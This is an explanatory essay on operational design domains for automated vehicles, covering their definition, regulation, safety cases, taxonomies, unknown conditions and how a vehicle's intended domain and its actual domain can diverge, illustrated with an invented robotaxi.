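# Operational design domains and the limits of arguing from past safe driving

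## What an operational design domain is

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of operating conditions in which a developer has designed an automated vehicle to drive itself. It usually specifies the geographic area, kinds of road, weather, hours of the day and traffic. The developer writes these conditions down, and engineers design and test the vehicle to them. In some places, the developer must also declare them to a regulator before the vehicle may drive itself on public roads. If conditions are outside the domain, the vehicle should not set off, or, if it is already driving, it should stop or hand over to a person.

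An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task for sustained periods without a human driving. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) lists the parts of this task: steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road and responding to what appears there, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to other road users. Choosing the destination is not part of the task. Cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead is not an ADS, because it does one part of the task and leaves the rest to the driver.

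SAE International, an engineering body that publishes vehicle standards, sorts driving automation into six levels in its standard J3016. From Level 0 to Level 2 a person drives, with varying amounts of help. Even at Level 2, where the car both steers and brakes, the person must watch the road constantly. From Level 3 upwards an ADS drives. A Level 3 system may ask the person in the driver's seat to take over, so that person must stay ready. A Level 4 system cannot rely on a person to take over, so if a sensor fails or a storm comes in, the ADS has to bring the vehicle to a safe stop. Its designers can vouch for that only in conditions they have planned for, which is why a Level 4 vehicle, such as a robotaxi with an empty driver's seat, needs a domain. A Level 5 vehicle could drive wherever and whenever a competent human could, so in principle it would have no boundary of its own.

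### The definition and its parts

J3016 defines an ODD as the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system ... is specifically designed to function". These include "environmental, geographical, and time-of-day restrictions" and the required presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. The geographical area can be a whole city, a list of mapped streets or one motorway corridor. Road type covers features such as speed limits, lane markings and whether a barrier separates oncoming traffic. Weather matters because rain, snow and fog shorten the range of sensors and lengthen braking distances. Time of day matters partly because it affects the light and partly because it affects who is on the streets, such as children leaving school or drinkers going home at closing time. Traffic conditions often require something to be absent, as when a motorway system depends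 on there being no pedestrians.

The list is open, since the definition introduces it with "including, but not limited to". Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, objects that J3016 never defines "operating condition" or "restriction". He offers a stricter definition, which describes the surroundings by attributes, such as road type or the presence of pedestrians. Each attribute has a value at a given time and place. An ODD specification is a list of statements, each of which limits one attribute.

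An invented robotaxi service makes this concrete. Its developer limits it to one city, to roads up to 40 mph, and to no more than moderate rain. In Shakeri's form the specification has three lines:

- location: inside the city boundary
- posted speed limit: 40 mph or less
- rain intensity: moderate or less

The domain is the set of all situations in which all three statements are true. Shakeri points out that a finite specification can describe an infinite set. The domain here includes every hour of the night, every junction in the city and fog of any thickness, because none of the statements mentions these conditions. Engineers have drawn up taxonomies (standard lists of attributes) to help developers notice such omissions.

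The target operational domain (TOD) is the real-world conditions of the place and time of deployment. People easily confuse it with the ODD, which is a property of the vehicle and, as Shakeri notes, changes whenever the developer changes the sensors or the design. Suppose the robotaxi's city has trams, steep hills and cloudbursts on many summer afternoons. All of these are in the TOD, but the cloudbursts are outside the ODD, so the company must either improve the system until it can widen the ODD or suspend the service in heavy rain.

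The specification is distinct from the conditions at a given moment, which are one set of values at one time and place. At 5.40 pm the robotaxi is on a 30 mph street in light rain, and all three statements in its specification are true. By 6 pm the rain is torrential and one of them is false. ODD monitoring continuously compares present conditions with the specification. It can check only what the specification mentions and the sensors can measure, which is one reason why the conditions a vehicle actually drives in, its de facto domain, can differ from the written one.

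### Where regulators require a declared domain

California and the European Union already require manufacturers to declare an ODD. Under the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV)'s *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a permit applicant must identify the domain and certify that its vehicles are designed to be incapable of driving themselves outside it. The DMV adopted the current version on 28 April 2026, with some provisions to follow later, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). In the EU, the manufacturer sets the conditions and boundaries, but the European Commission lists conditions that the ADS must be able to recognise, including rain and snow, time of day, light, fog, lane markings and road category. When the vehicle reaches a boundary, it must stop itself in the safest possible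 place. The EU rules cover automated parking and vehicles that work in a predefined area or on a fixed route. Since March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) has exempted automated parking from the cap of 1,500 registrations a year for each vehicle type.

The United Nations and the United Kingdom are not as far along. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted a regulation on ADS on 24 June 2026. The countries concerned have six months from 30 July to object, according to a United Nations notice (2026), so the regulation cannot enter into force before late January 2027. The forum also drafted a companion global technical regulation, which takes effect only through each country's own procedures. That draft requires manufacturers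 to describe the ODD, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The working group still lists a common taxonomy for those descriptions as a future topic, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG*. In Great Britain, the scheme for authorising vehicles under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is expected to start in the second half of 2027, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The National Law Review's *UK Government Opens Consultation on Draft Safety Principles for Automated Vehicles* lists ten draft principles, one of which would confine self-driving to the limits for which the developer designed the vehicle. That principle presupposes a known domain, but it is still a draft, and the consultation on it closed only on 9 September 2026.

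### The safety case and its inductive step

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. It divides one overall claim into smaller claims about matters such as braking, perception and remote support, and supports each with test results, calculations or analysis. The California DMV requires every applicant to submit a description of its safety case. According to the meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the UN rules rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail vehicle tests. Showing that a system is safe therefore depends in large part on the quality of the argument.

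For an automated vehicle, the stated environment is the ODD. The robotaxi company's overall claim would be that its ADS is acceptably safe in this city, on roads up to 40 mph, in no worse than moderate rain. The company derived its requirements from that domain and ran its tests there, so it has no grounds for a claim about snow or motorways. European law applies the same limit to its safety standard. The European Commission defines "unreasonable risk" as an overall level of risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the ODD. If the robotaxi aquaplanes and crashes in a cloudburst, the crash does not contradict the claim about moderate rain, but it raises the question of why the vehicle was still driving. A complete safety case therefore also needs an argument that the vehicle will detect the ODD's boundary and respond to it.

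Even inside the domain, the evidence covers less than the safety case claims. The company can test some thousands of combinations of street, weather and traffic, but the domain contains far more. The safety case therefore has to infer that the system will be safe throughout the domain because it was safe in the conditions tested. This is an inductive argument, one that goes from observed cases to unobserved ones, and its conclusion can be false even when its premises are true. Calculations in a safety case can also depend on induction. For example, stopping distance follows by arithmetic from speed, reaction time and tyre grip, but the figure for grip comes from measurements on particular roads, and applying it to the city's other roads is another inductive step.

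California requires a maker of ordinary light vehicles to certify at least 50,000 autonomous miles on public roads "throughout the intended operational design domain" before it can apply to deploy them. Suppose a robotaxi company drives its miles between May and September and has no serious crash. Its specification has no line about seasons, so the domain includes November, when there are wet leaves on the road and dusk falls during the school run. The summer record is good evidence about November only if these differences do not affect how the system drives. The requirement to test throughout the domain pushes the company to spread its miles over the conditions it knows about, but the company cannot deliberately test in conditions nobody has thought of.

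### Known and unknown conditions

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which means safety from hazards that arise when nothing has broken. For example, a camera can work as its maker intended and still miss a pedestrian against a low sun. The standard sorts scenarios, which are sequences of traffic scenes over time, into four areas according to whether the developers know of them and whether they lead the system into hazardous behaviour.

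| Area | What the standard asks of developers | Example from the robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| Known, not hazardous | Confirm that the system behaves safely, and keep it so as the design changes | Light rain on a straight street by day |
| Known, hazardous | Evaluate the risk; if it is too high, improve the system or restrict its use | Spray from a bus hides a cyclist from the cameras |
| Unknown, hazardous | Search for such scenarios with reasonable effort, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable | Nobody can give one in advance |
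| Unknown, not hazardous | No risk to reduce; scenarios that come to light join the known ones | A new kind of street decoration that the vehicle passes without trouble |

When a developer follows the standard by restricting the system's use, it narrows the ODD. Engineers may well have set the robotaxi's limit of moderate rain because they identified downpours as a known hazardous scenario, in which the sensors performed badly, and could not fix the problem in time. A developer can exclude a condition in this way only if it has identified that condition.

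A known unknown is a condition that developers have identified but whose frequency or effect on the system they do not know. The robotaxi's engineers may have written down "low sun reflected from a wet road" without knowing how many hours a year it occurs in their city, or how much it shortens the range at which the cameras can detect a pedestrian. They can count the hours and test the cameras, then classify the scenario as hazardous or harmless.

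An unknown unknown is a condition that developers have not identified, so no requirement, test or monitor exists for it. Examples can be given only in hindsight. For instance, a lorry carrying old traffic lights to a scrapyard might pull out in front of the robotaxi, and the ADS might mistake the cargo for signals and brake hard in moving traffic. The engineers would then add the scenario to their list and write a test for it. But the scenario was already within all three lines of the specification before they identified it, because the lorry was in the city, on a 30 mph road, in dry weather.

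Two requirements in European law bear on such a case. The European Commission requires the ADS to cope with all "reasonably foreseeable" critical scenarios in the ODD, which can include very rare ones. That wording seems to exclude events that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. But the manufacturer must also declare the ADS free of unreasonable safety risks, which the regulation measures as an overall level of risk within the domain. That level includes harm from conditions that nobody identified.

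## Whether a written domain can capture what is known about driving conditions

The lorry carrying old traffic lights was inside the robotaxi's domain because the specification had only three lines, none about cargo. A developer can write a longer specification, and standards bodies have published taxonomies to help. These prevent many omissions, but even a long specification can miss a condition in several ways.

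### The attribute tree

ISO 34503, published as ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), is the international standard for describing a domain. It arranges driving conditions in a tree with three main branches. Scenery elements are the fixed parts of the surroundings, including traffic lights and movable bridges. Environmental conditions are mainly weather and light. Dynamic elements are movable objects and road users.

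| Main branch | What comes under it | Possible entries for the robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery elements | Zones; the drivable area (type, geometry, lanes, signs, edge, surface); junctions; basic, special and temporary structures | City streets up to 40 mph; roundabouts and signalled junctions |
| Environmental conditions | Temperature, wind, rainfall and snowfall; particles in the air; light; connectivity | No snow; rain up to moderate; day and night |
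| Dynamic elements | Road users; the vehicle itself | Cars, lorries, buses, trams, cyclists, pedestrians |

A developer who works down the tree has to consider conditions that the robotaxi's three lines left out. The tree's entry for particles in the air covers fog and smoke, and its entry for the surface of the drivable area covers ice and standing water. The tree developed from PAS 1883, a British document from 2020. BSI's *Operational design domain implementation of BS ISO 34503 2023 guide* (2025) is a new edition of PAS 1883 that explains how to apply the ISO standard and gives more examples.

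A shared tree also makes domains comparable. ASAM, an association of carmakers, suppliers and software vendors, gives an example in its concept paper for OpenODD, a machine-readable format for writing domains. In the example, a city's streets can have cyclists, dense traffic, fog and snow, but no lorries. A vehicle's domain covers lorries but excludes the other four conditions. Comparing the two descriptions is enough to show that the vehicle must not drive itself in that city. ASAM (2025) released version 1.0.0 of OpenODD in April 2025. A written domain works well for conditions that developers know about and the tree includes.

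### Permissive and restrictive definitions

A specification also needs a rule for conditions it does not mention. A permissive definition puts a condition inside the domain unless a statement excludes it, while a restrictive definition leaves it outside unless a statement includes it. ASAM gives the example of a blank specification, which refers to a taxonomy but makes no statements about it. The domain then contains everything in the taxonomy if the specification is permissive, and nothing in it if the specification is restrictive.

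The robotaxi's three-line specification was permissive, which is how Shakeri reads any attribute that a specification leaves out. Here is part of the same domain written both ways, with two attributes added to the restrictive version:

| Attribute | Permissive version: exclude | Restrictive version: include |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Anywhere beyond the city boundary | Inside the city boundary |
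| Posted speed limit | Above 40 mph | 40 mph or less |
| Rain | Heavier than moderate | None, light or moderate |
| Road surface | (no statement) | Dry or wet asphalt, without standing water |
| Road users | (no statement) | Cars, vans, lorries, buses, trams, motorcyclists, cyclists, pedestrians |

Suppose a sofa has fallen off a van and lies across the lane of a dry 30 mph street. The permissive version includes this situation because none of its exclusions applies, so the company's safety claim covers it whether or not any engineer has considered sofas. The restrictive version is less clear. No line includes sofas, and the ISO tree has no obvious place for them. A sofa is movable, so it should be a dynamic element, but the headings under that branch are for road users and the vehicle itself. Read strictly, the restrictive version excludes the sofa, so the robotaxi has left its domain even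 though the street and weather are ordinary.

Suppose a cloudburst ended an hour ago and half a metre of water still lies in an underpass. The permissive version puts the underpass inside the domain because it is in the city, its speed limit is 30 mph, and no rain is falling. The company excluded heavy rain to keep the vehicle away from cloudbursts, but that exclusion stops applying when the rain stops, before the water has drained. The restrictive version puts the underpass outside because it includes only surfaces without standing water, so its author did not need to think of underpasses.

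ASAM recommends that developers consider the restrictive form as the default for a whole specification. Its reasoning comes from Connected Places Catapult's *Design considerations for ODD ontology* (2020), a British paper on matching test scenarios to domains. According to the paper, a restrictive definition clearly excludes from the domain any real-world feature that the taxonomy lacks, while a permissive definition leaves it unclear whether the vehicle may encounter that feature. Excluding such features fits the SAE definition, since nobody is likely to have "specifically designed" a system for a feature that nobody foresaw.

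That reasoning goes too far if a developer applies it to every detail. Every situation on the road is new in some respect, such as a van in an unusual colour or a pedestrian carrying a cello. If each unlisted detail put a situation outside the domain, the vehicle would never be inside it. A developer can also design for sofas without foreseeing them, by making the vehicle stop for any solid object in its lane. How well the restrictive form works therefore depends on the choice of categories. A line that includes "stationary objects more than 20 cm high" covers sofas without naming them, as well as mattresses, ladders and objects that have never yet been dropped on a road. The developer then needs evidence that the vehicle can handle the full range of these objects.

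### Conditions missing from the list

Even when a developer is careful, a condition may be missing from the taxonomy, a listed condition may have a vague boundary, or several listed conditions may combine in a way that nobody has considered.

In 2019 Koopman and Fratrik, in *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events*, tried to reduce the number of missing conditions by publishing the factors they had found relevant when validating automated vehicles. Their list covers four areas:

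- the operational design domain, including terrain and environmental conditions
- the detection of objects and events, and the response to them
- vehicle manoeuvres
- the management of faults

In this scheme the sofa fits better among objects to detect than among conditions of the domain, which suggests that a domain description alone cannot cover everything a developer needs to consider. Koopman and Fratrik concede that any such list is unlikely to be complete. They offer theirs as a starting point for a public master list that would prevent gaps "due to missing known issues". A public list can do this because once one company has met a lorry carrying traffic lights, others can learn about it from the list, but the list cannot include something that no company has met or imagined.

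The bodies that write taxonomies acknowledge that a written domain will be incomplete. ISO accepts that, in all practical cases, a domain definition will not cover every attribute or occurrence in the place of deployment. According to ASAM, PAS 1883 notes that its list of attributes can never be exhaustive. The University of York's *Defining the operating environment* adds that none of the published taxonomies would guarantee completeness, so developers and assessors have to judge case by case whether a description is sufficient.

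ASAM treats completeness as relative to a taxonomy. A specification is complete if it puts every attribute value in its taxonomy either inside or outside the domain, which a reviewer can check line by line. But the reviewer cannot tell from the document whether the taxonomy itself covers all real driving conditions.

Shakeri arrives at a similar distinction by criticising the phrase "ODD taxonomy". A domain belongs to one particular system, but ISO 34503 and PAS 1883 list road types, weather and traffic, which are the same for every vehicle. In his view, what they classify is the operational domain, meaning the physical surroundings in which vehicles drive. He represents the operational domain as the set of all combinations of attribute values:

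OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ

Here D₁ is the set of values the first attribute can take, such as none, light, moderate and heavy for rain, and n is the number of attributes. A taxonomy lists the attributes and their values, and the developer specifies the ODD as a subset of the possible combinations of values.

Under the formula, a missing attribute does more harm than a missing line. If the robotaxi's developer forgets a line about standing water, a reviewer who has the taxonomy can notice the gap. But if the taxonomy has no attribute for loose objects, a street with a sofa on it and the same street without one have identical values for every attribute. Shakeri's model therefore treats them as a single element of the operational domain. Any specification built on that taxonomy, whether permissive or restrictive, must include both streets or exclude both.

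Connected Places Catapult's argument for restrictive definitions therefore works better for people than for software. A person reading a restrictive definition can see that it does not list sofas, but a monitoring program checks only the listed attributes and, if all of them are acceptable, reports that the vehicle is inside its domain.

### Vague edges

The robotaxi is allowed to drive in moderate rain but not in heavy rain, and two engineers could disagree about which is falling. ASAM addresses this by requiring a binary boundary, so that every situation is either inside or outside the domain. In an example from its concept paper, rain is heavy when more than 5 mm falls per hour in droplets more than 1 mm across, which a computer can determine from the two measurements.

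A numerical limit removes the ambiguity of the word, but the measurement can still be wrong. Suppose the vehicle's rain sensor has an error of up to 1 mm per hour. When it reads 4.5, the true rate could be 5.5, which is over the limit. Shakeri lists how to handle measurement errors among the problems his model leaves open.

The number is also only a proxy for how well the vehicle can see and brake. Under the example rule, rain at 6 mm per hour in droplets of 0.9 mm does not count as heavy, although it might obscure a camera's view just as much as rain that does. A camera's performance is also likely to fall gradually as rain increases, not suddenly at 5 mm per hour. The developer can allow for both problems with a margin, for instance by testing the vehicle in rain of up to 8 mm per hour and setting the limit at 5. Vague edges are the easiest of the three difficulties to handle, because the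 developer knows which condition to measure.

### Combinations

Suppose a taxonomy has only 20 attributes, each with five possible values. That gives 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, combinations. At one test per second, testing each combination once would take about three million years.

A million simulators working in parallel could finish this testing in about three years. Many cells also describe conditions that cannot occur together, such as heavy snowfall at 30 °C, but even if only one cell in a thousand were possible, about 95 billion would remain. One test per cell would not be enough, because a cell specifies the conditions but not what road users do. For example, a wet junction at dusk with a cyclist present is one cell, but the cyclist can approach at different speeds, from any side, with or without lights.

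A written domain doesn't have to list every cell, as the robotaxi's three lines show, but each line limits one attribute regardless of the others. The vehicle might be safe at 40 mph on a dry road at night and in moderate rain by day, yet unsafe at 40 mph in moderate rain at night, even though that combination satisfies all three lines.

Conditional statements can remove such combinations. In one of ASAM's examples, a vehicle may drive at up to 80 km/h, but only up to 40 km/h in heavy fog. To write that statement, someone must already know that fog and speed interact. Twenty attributes form 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three and 4,845 groups of four. A team could discuss 190 pairs in a few weeks, but it is unlikely to give thousands of larger groups the same attention. A hazard can therefore remain unknown even when the list includes every condition that contributes to it.

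### The argument that a complete domain is impossible

Some engineers conclude that no complete domain is possible, even in principle. Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles*, call it "inherently impossible" to define a domain that describes every situation the vehicle must cope with. Their argument has three steps:

1. To write a finite specification, developers must divide the surroundings into a part that is relevant to the vehicle and a part that is not.
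2. Anything physically possible can happen on a road, including things that the developers placed in the irrelevant part.
3. Every such division is therefore wrong somewhere, and the vehicle will meet conditions against which nobody has tested it.

Marko and colleagues say that even on motorways, where engineers know the typical objects and how they behave, a developer could overlook extreme weather or a cyclist who has no legal right to be there. They expect many more surprises in city traffic. The surroundings also change after the developer has written the domain. Writing in October 2020, they mention electric scooters and the face masks of the pandemic, which may require developers to retrain the software that recognises pedestrians. The University of York uses the term "open context" for such an environment, which nobody can fully specify at design time because it is too complex or keeps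 changing.

The argument shows that no developer can describe every situation in advance, but not that every boundary is wrong. "Inside the city boundary" is a finite statement, yet every situation either satisfies it or doesn't, including situations that nobody has imagined. A developer can draw a boundary around a region without knowing everything in it, but cannot derive a requirement and a test for each situation inside.

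Gyllenhammar, Johansson and colleagues (2020) build on this point in *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation of an Automated Driving System*, where they use the domain to limit the scope of the safety case and of the testing. On this view, a domain only has to state where the safety claim applies. Warg (2020) goes further in *ESPLANADE*, the final report of a Swedish research project whose partners included Volvo Cars, and calls the enumeration of situations in risk assessment "both intractable and unnecessary". There are too many situations to list, and Warg argues that listing them is unnecessary because the developer can exclude some through the domain and the automated driving system can reduce the risk of others by driving cautiously.

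The project proposed listing types of incident instead of situations. The developer first sets a budget, the highest acceptable frequency for each class of harm, such as light injuries, severe injuries and deaths. The developer then sorts all possible incidents into types and sets a safety goal for each type, so that meeting all the goals keeps total harm within the budget. For the robotaxi, the types might be collisions with people on foot or on bicycles, collisions with vehicles, collisions with anything else, and harm without a collision. These four types cover every possible incident by definition. Hitting the sofa is a collision with something else, and stalling in the flooded underpass is harm without a collision, whether or not anyone foresaw either event.

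This reply explains what a domain is for, since the company can state its claim precisely without listing every situation. But the company still has to show that the claim is true, and a complete set of incident types does not establish how often each type will occur. To show that collisions with "anything else" stay within budget, the company needs to know how often such objects lie on the city's streets and how its vehicle responds to them. Warg argues that a model of the driving environment is adequately complete if it rests on a representative set of data. Data from 2019 would have contained few pedestrians in face masks, and nobody could have known that year that the data were about to become unrepresentative. Without a list of situations, the argument still relies on induction from recorded driving to future driving.

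Marko and colleagues are closer to this position than their talk of impossibility suggests. They ask for methods that let engineers choose a domain that the vehicle will stay inside "with high statistical probability". They also want the vehicle to detect the rare exceptions, fall back to a safe minimum of functions, and record what happened so the developer can improve the system. Both groups therefore give up the complete list and rely on both statistics and detection.

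### Four strategies for staying inside

Detection matters because a boundary protects people only if the vehicle stays within it. Gyllenhammar and colleagues describe four general strategies for keeping the vehicle inside the boundary, and Warg summarises them. The robotaxi service examples are invented.

- **Build the limit into the system.** If the domain has a maximum speed of 60 km/h, the developer can simply make the ADS unable to drive faster. The vehicle then needs no check on the road.
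- **Check before accepting the trip.** The robotaxi company can look at the weather forecast and refuse a ride that would run into a cloudburst.
- **Fix the condition in advance.** The company can mark every street with a limit above 40 mph on its map, and the route planner will never use one.
- **Measure on the road.** A rain sensor can report that the rain has become too heavy, and the vehicle can stop or change its route.

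These strategies do not answer the objection about conditions that nobody has identified. Each requires someone to decide first what to build in, check, mark or measure, so a sensor chosen to detect rain, for example, will not detect a sofa on the road.

Fixing conditions in advance still offers some protection against unknown hazards. If the company removes all low-lying underpasses from its map, perhaps because satellite positioning works badly there, it also avoids the floods, even if no one has thought of flooding. A smaller and simpler domain contains fewer surprises, but it makes the service less useful, and some surprises will remain on the streets it still covers.

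A year later Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues (2021), in *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*, added a fallback. A minimal risk condition is a state, such as being stopped at the roadside, that the vehicle enters when it can no longer continue safely. They argue for a hierarchy of such conditions because the best place to stop depends on what has gone wrong. A vehicle with a failing camera may still be able to reach a lay-by, while one that has lost its steering cannot. A fallback can help with an unforeseen cause if the vehicle can detect its effect. For example, the robotaxi can slow down whenever its sensors disagree, without identifying the reason. If the sensors agree but are all wrong, as they might be about the traffic lights on the lorry, nothing triggers the fallback.

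### What practitioners report

In *Setting AI in context*, Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues (2022) studied what happens in practice at companies. They interviewed 13 people for about an hour each. Seven worked for suppliers that sell systems directly to carmakers, four for carmakers in Sweden, China and Japan, one for a Japanese research company and one for the Swedish Transport Administration. The researchers sorted the interviewees' statements into themes, presented them to a focus group of four interviewees, and reported those that a majority accepted.

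All 13 accepted the SAE definition of an ODD, and all 13 complained that there was no standard format for writing one. Most also thought the definition incomplete, mainly because it leaves out the state of the vehicle, such as what its sensors can do. They disagreed about where to begin when writing an ODD. One described starting from the intended use, exploring the conditions in which it takes place and deriving the domain from them. Another described starting with a domain, finding the uses that fit it and adjusting the domain and uses to fit each other.

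The themes the focus group accepted include the difficulties expected from the conceptual analysis. Interviewees had no accepted method for deciding when a domain was complete, and they thought it impossible to list every scenario in it. They did not know what "good weather conditions" meant in a document from another team. Because of this uncertainty, some developers started with an overly narrow domain and widened it in small steps, which could lead to long development times or overcautious systems.

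A more troubling finding concerns things that people did know. Interviewees reported that engineers made assumptions about driving conditions without recording them as assumptions, so the people who later wrote the software could not tell which statements were facts and which were guesses. Those people often had no part in defining the domain, and sometimes had no direct contact with whoever wrote it. At the robotaxi company, an engineer might design the braking software on the assumption that the city clears fallen leaves within a day. If the specification omits that assumption, nobody will check it when the service expands to a suburb that clears its leaves once a week. A better taxonomy would correct this failure of record-keeping only if someone used it to ask the engineer about fallen leaves.

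Thirteen interviews cannot show how common these problems are. Most were at a single supplier, and the focus group consisted of people who had already given their views. The study also predates ISO 34503 and OpenODD, which address part of the complaint about formats. ISO 34503 has an annex on including the internal state of the vehicle. But standards have not ended the confusion over terms. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that Andreas Richter, who manages work on domains at Volkswagen Commercial Vehicles, told an ASAM seminar in 2026 that the industry is not always clear about terms. Even specialist documents use terms differently. VVM's *VV Methods Safety Assurance Position Paper* (2023), from a German research project, uses "operational domain" for what ISO calls the target operational domain, while Shakeri uses it for the surroundings in which vehicles drive in general.

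More recently, Hillen, Lorenz and colleagues at the Fraunhofer institutes in Germany collected the requirements that standards and industry reports place on domain descriptions, then looked for published methods that meet them (*Navigating the landscape of operational design domains*, 2025). They found that safety engineers still lack guidance on writing a good description, and concluded that one description cannot serve every engineering purpose because the requirements differ too much. The robotaxi company might need a page that a city official can read, a detailed file for generating simulated tests, and a short set of measurable limits for the vehicle to monitor.

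Several descriptions of one domain can disagree, especially after a change. Hillen and colleagues write that changes to domains need to be managed and that methods for doing so are lacking. Suppose the robotaxi company learns about flooded underpasses and adds standing water to the file for its simulated tests. Unless someone also updates the limits that the vehicle monitors, the company's vehicles will continue to drive into the water even though its engineers know about the hazard.

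## How the intended domain and the de facto domain come apart

When a robotaxi drives into a flooded underpass that its engineers already know about, it is operating outside the conditions its developer intended. Describing this failure requires distinguishing three sets of conditions. The intended domain is the ODD as the developer wrote and meant it. The de facto domain is the set of conditions the vehicle actually drives in while in service, whether or not the ODD includes them. The capability domain is the set of conditions in which the system meets its safety target, whether or not anyone has identified them.

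Ideally, the de facto domain would lie inside the intended domain, and the intended domain inside the capability domain. The vehicle would then drive only where its developer meant it to, and would meet its safety target everywhere it drove. In practice the robotaxi can find itself in any of four positions:

| | Within the capability domain | Beyond the capability domain |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the intended domain** | Light rain on a 30 mph street | Low sun on a wet road hides a pedestrian from the cameras |
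| **Outside the intended domain** | An outdated map sends the vehicle onto a dry, quiet 50 mph road | The rain sensor reads too low in a cloudburst |

The danger is in the right-hand column, where the robotaxi is outside its capability domain, but only the rows, which show whether it is inside its intended domain, are easy to check. That check takes a rain gauge and a copy of the specification. The same tools can't show whether the robotaxi is inside its capability domain, because a safety target is a rate, such as a number of serious crashes per million miles. A system that crashes in low sun ten times as often as the target allows will still get through nearly every sunny evening without a crash.

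The capability domain also changes from hour to hour. *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues, 2020) describes a proposal by Colwell and colleagues for a "restricted operational domain". Programs that monitor the system's health work out which extra restrictions currently apply, and another program checks whether the vehicle is keeping to them. If mud covers one of its side cameras, the robotaxi might have to stay below 20 mph until someone cleans the lens, even though the written domain still allows 40.

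### Three mismatches

**Driving outside the intended domain without noticing.** Suppose the robotaxi depot changes the wax in its car wash. Water now runs off the windscreen so quickly that the optical rain sensor registers light rain in a cloudburst, and the vehicle keeps driving at 40 mph. Heavy rain was on the engineers' list, but the effect of the wax on the sensor was an unknown unknown. The outdated map in the table causes the same mismatch, but through a known condition, since everyone at the company knows that councils change speed limits.

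An unnoticed exit from the domain can be dangerous even while the vehicle is driving well. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes a hypothetical vehicle that can still drive but can no longer carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings the vehicle to a safe stop. Passengers would notice nothing unless a component failed, and then whether the vehicle could stop safely would depend on luck. A vehicle near a boundary might cross it many times without detecting it.

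**A vehicle can be inside its intended domain but beyond its capability.** The robotaxi's engineers knew they didn't know how it would handle low sun reflected from a wet road, but the specification did not exclude those conditions. On a November afternoon, the cameras failed to detect a pedestrian in the glare. The lorry carrying old traffic lights caused the same kind of mismatch, but nobody had thought of that situation beforehand. The specification included both situations, so a program that compared present conditions with it would correctly report that the vehicle was inside its intended domain.

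*Automated vehicles* (2026) distinguishes driving failures within the ODD from reaching or exceeding its limits. It lists flooding, flash ice, local fog banks, local heavy rain and objects on the roadway as causes of failure within the ODD, but the robotaxi's specification excludes local heavy rain. The same weather can therefore produce either mismatch, depending on whether the developer's specification excludes it.

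**A vehicle can meet a condition that the document never classified.** Suppose a tank bursts at a brewery and covers a 30 mph street in foam. A permissive specification, which allows anything it doesn't exclude, puts the street inside the domain, while a restrictive one, which allows only what it lists, probably puts it outside. The engineers never made a decision about foam, so the answer depends on the form of the document.

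Foam was an unknown unknown, but a known condition can also go unclassified. An engineer knew about the fallen leaves, for example, but left them out of the specification. All three mismatches can therefore arise from known or unknown conditions. The company can deal with the known ones by updating its maps, measuring the glare and recording its assumptions, but it has no similarly specific tasks for dealing with the unknown ones.

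### The domain of a learned component

The second mismatch is especially hard to find when a component of the system uses machine learning. Ryan and McDermid, in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (2024), argue that such a component has its own actual domain, which human descriptions of roads and weather do not capture.

Ryan and McDermid accept that human descriptions of the operating domain work well for most machines. An engineer can choose parts that work between two temperatures and fit a sensor that detects when the temperature leaves that range. The operator also understands the environment in much the same way as the designer, and can act when something is wrong. Ryan and McDermid say that neither advantage applies to a component such as a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images.

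The input to such a network is an array of numbers, about 6.2 million for a single colour image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. Training adjusts the network until it gives mostly right answers for a set of example images. Whether it gives the right answer for a new image depends on the numbers in that image, and a condition such as "moderate rain" affects the answer only by changing those numbers. The network can therefore produce different results for two images that a person would describe in the same words. Ryan and McDermid show a photograph in which the object detector YOLO v5 labelled street art on a building as a bus. The robotaxi's specification doesn't mention murals. They also cite the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which the automated driving system repeatedly changed its classification of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle.

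They conclude that a developer who tightens the domain's definition, tests more unusual cases and trains on more data will at best "plug a few more holes", possibly at a cost out of proportion to the benefit. Worse, the developer may become more confident than the evidence warrants. Suppose the robotaxi company replaces "moderate rain" with twelve grades and drives a thousand test miles in each. The safety case looks far more thorough. But if the network's errors depend on how headlights reflect from wet tram rails, the company may learn very little from these tests about when those errors will occur.

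Ryan and McDermid propose that the human description still guide the design, but that developers probe the network after training to find where it fails and describe those gaps in terms a safety analyst can use. The analyst would look for a remedy elsewhere in the system, such as a lower speed or a second sensor for the robotaxi. Developers would retrain the network only if the risk were severe and no better remedy existed, because retraining can change the network's actual domain and force them to revise the safety analysis. A monitor on the vehicle would then watch for the limits developers had found, which may differ from the conditions that people find difficult, such as fog.

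The paper briefly states a position and reports no experiment, and its authors say they are "unsure how feasible such an approach would be". One obstacle is interpreting the network's internal values. If developers find that the network fails when a certain combination of these values is high, they still need to know what that combination corresponds to on a street. They would also have to decide whether the network may leave its de facto domain briefly, such as for a single frame of video.

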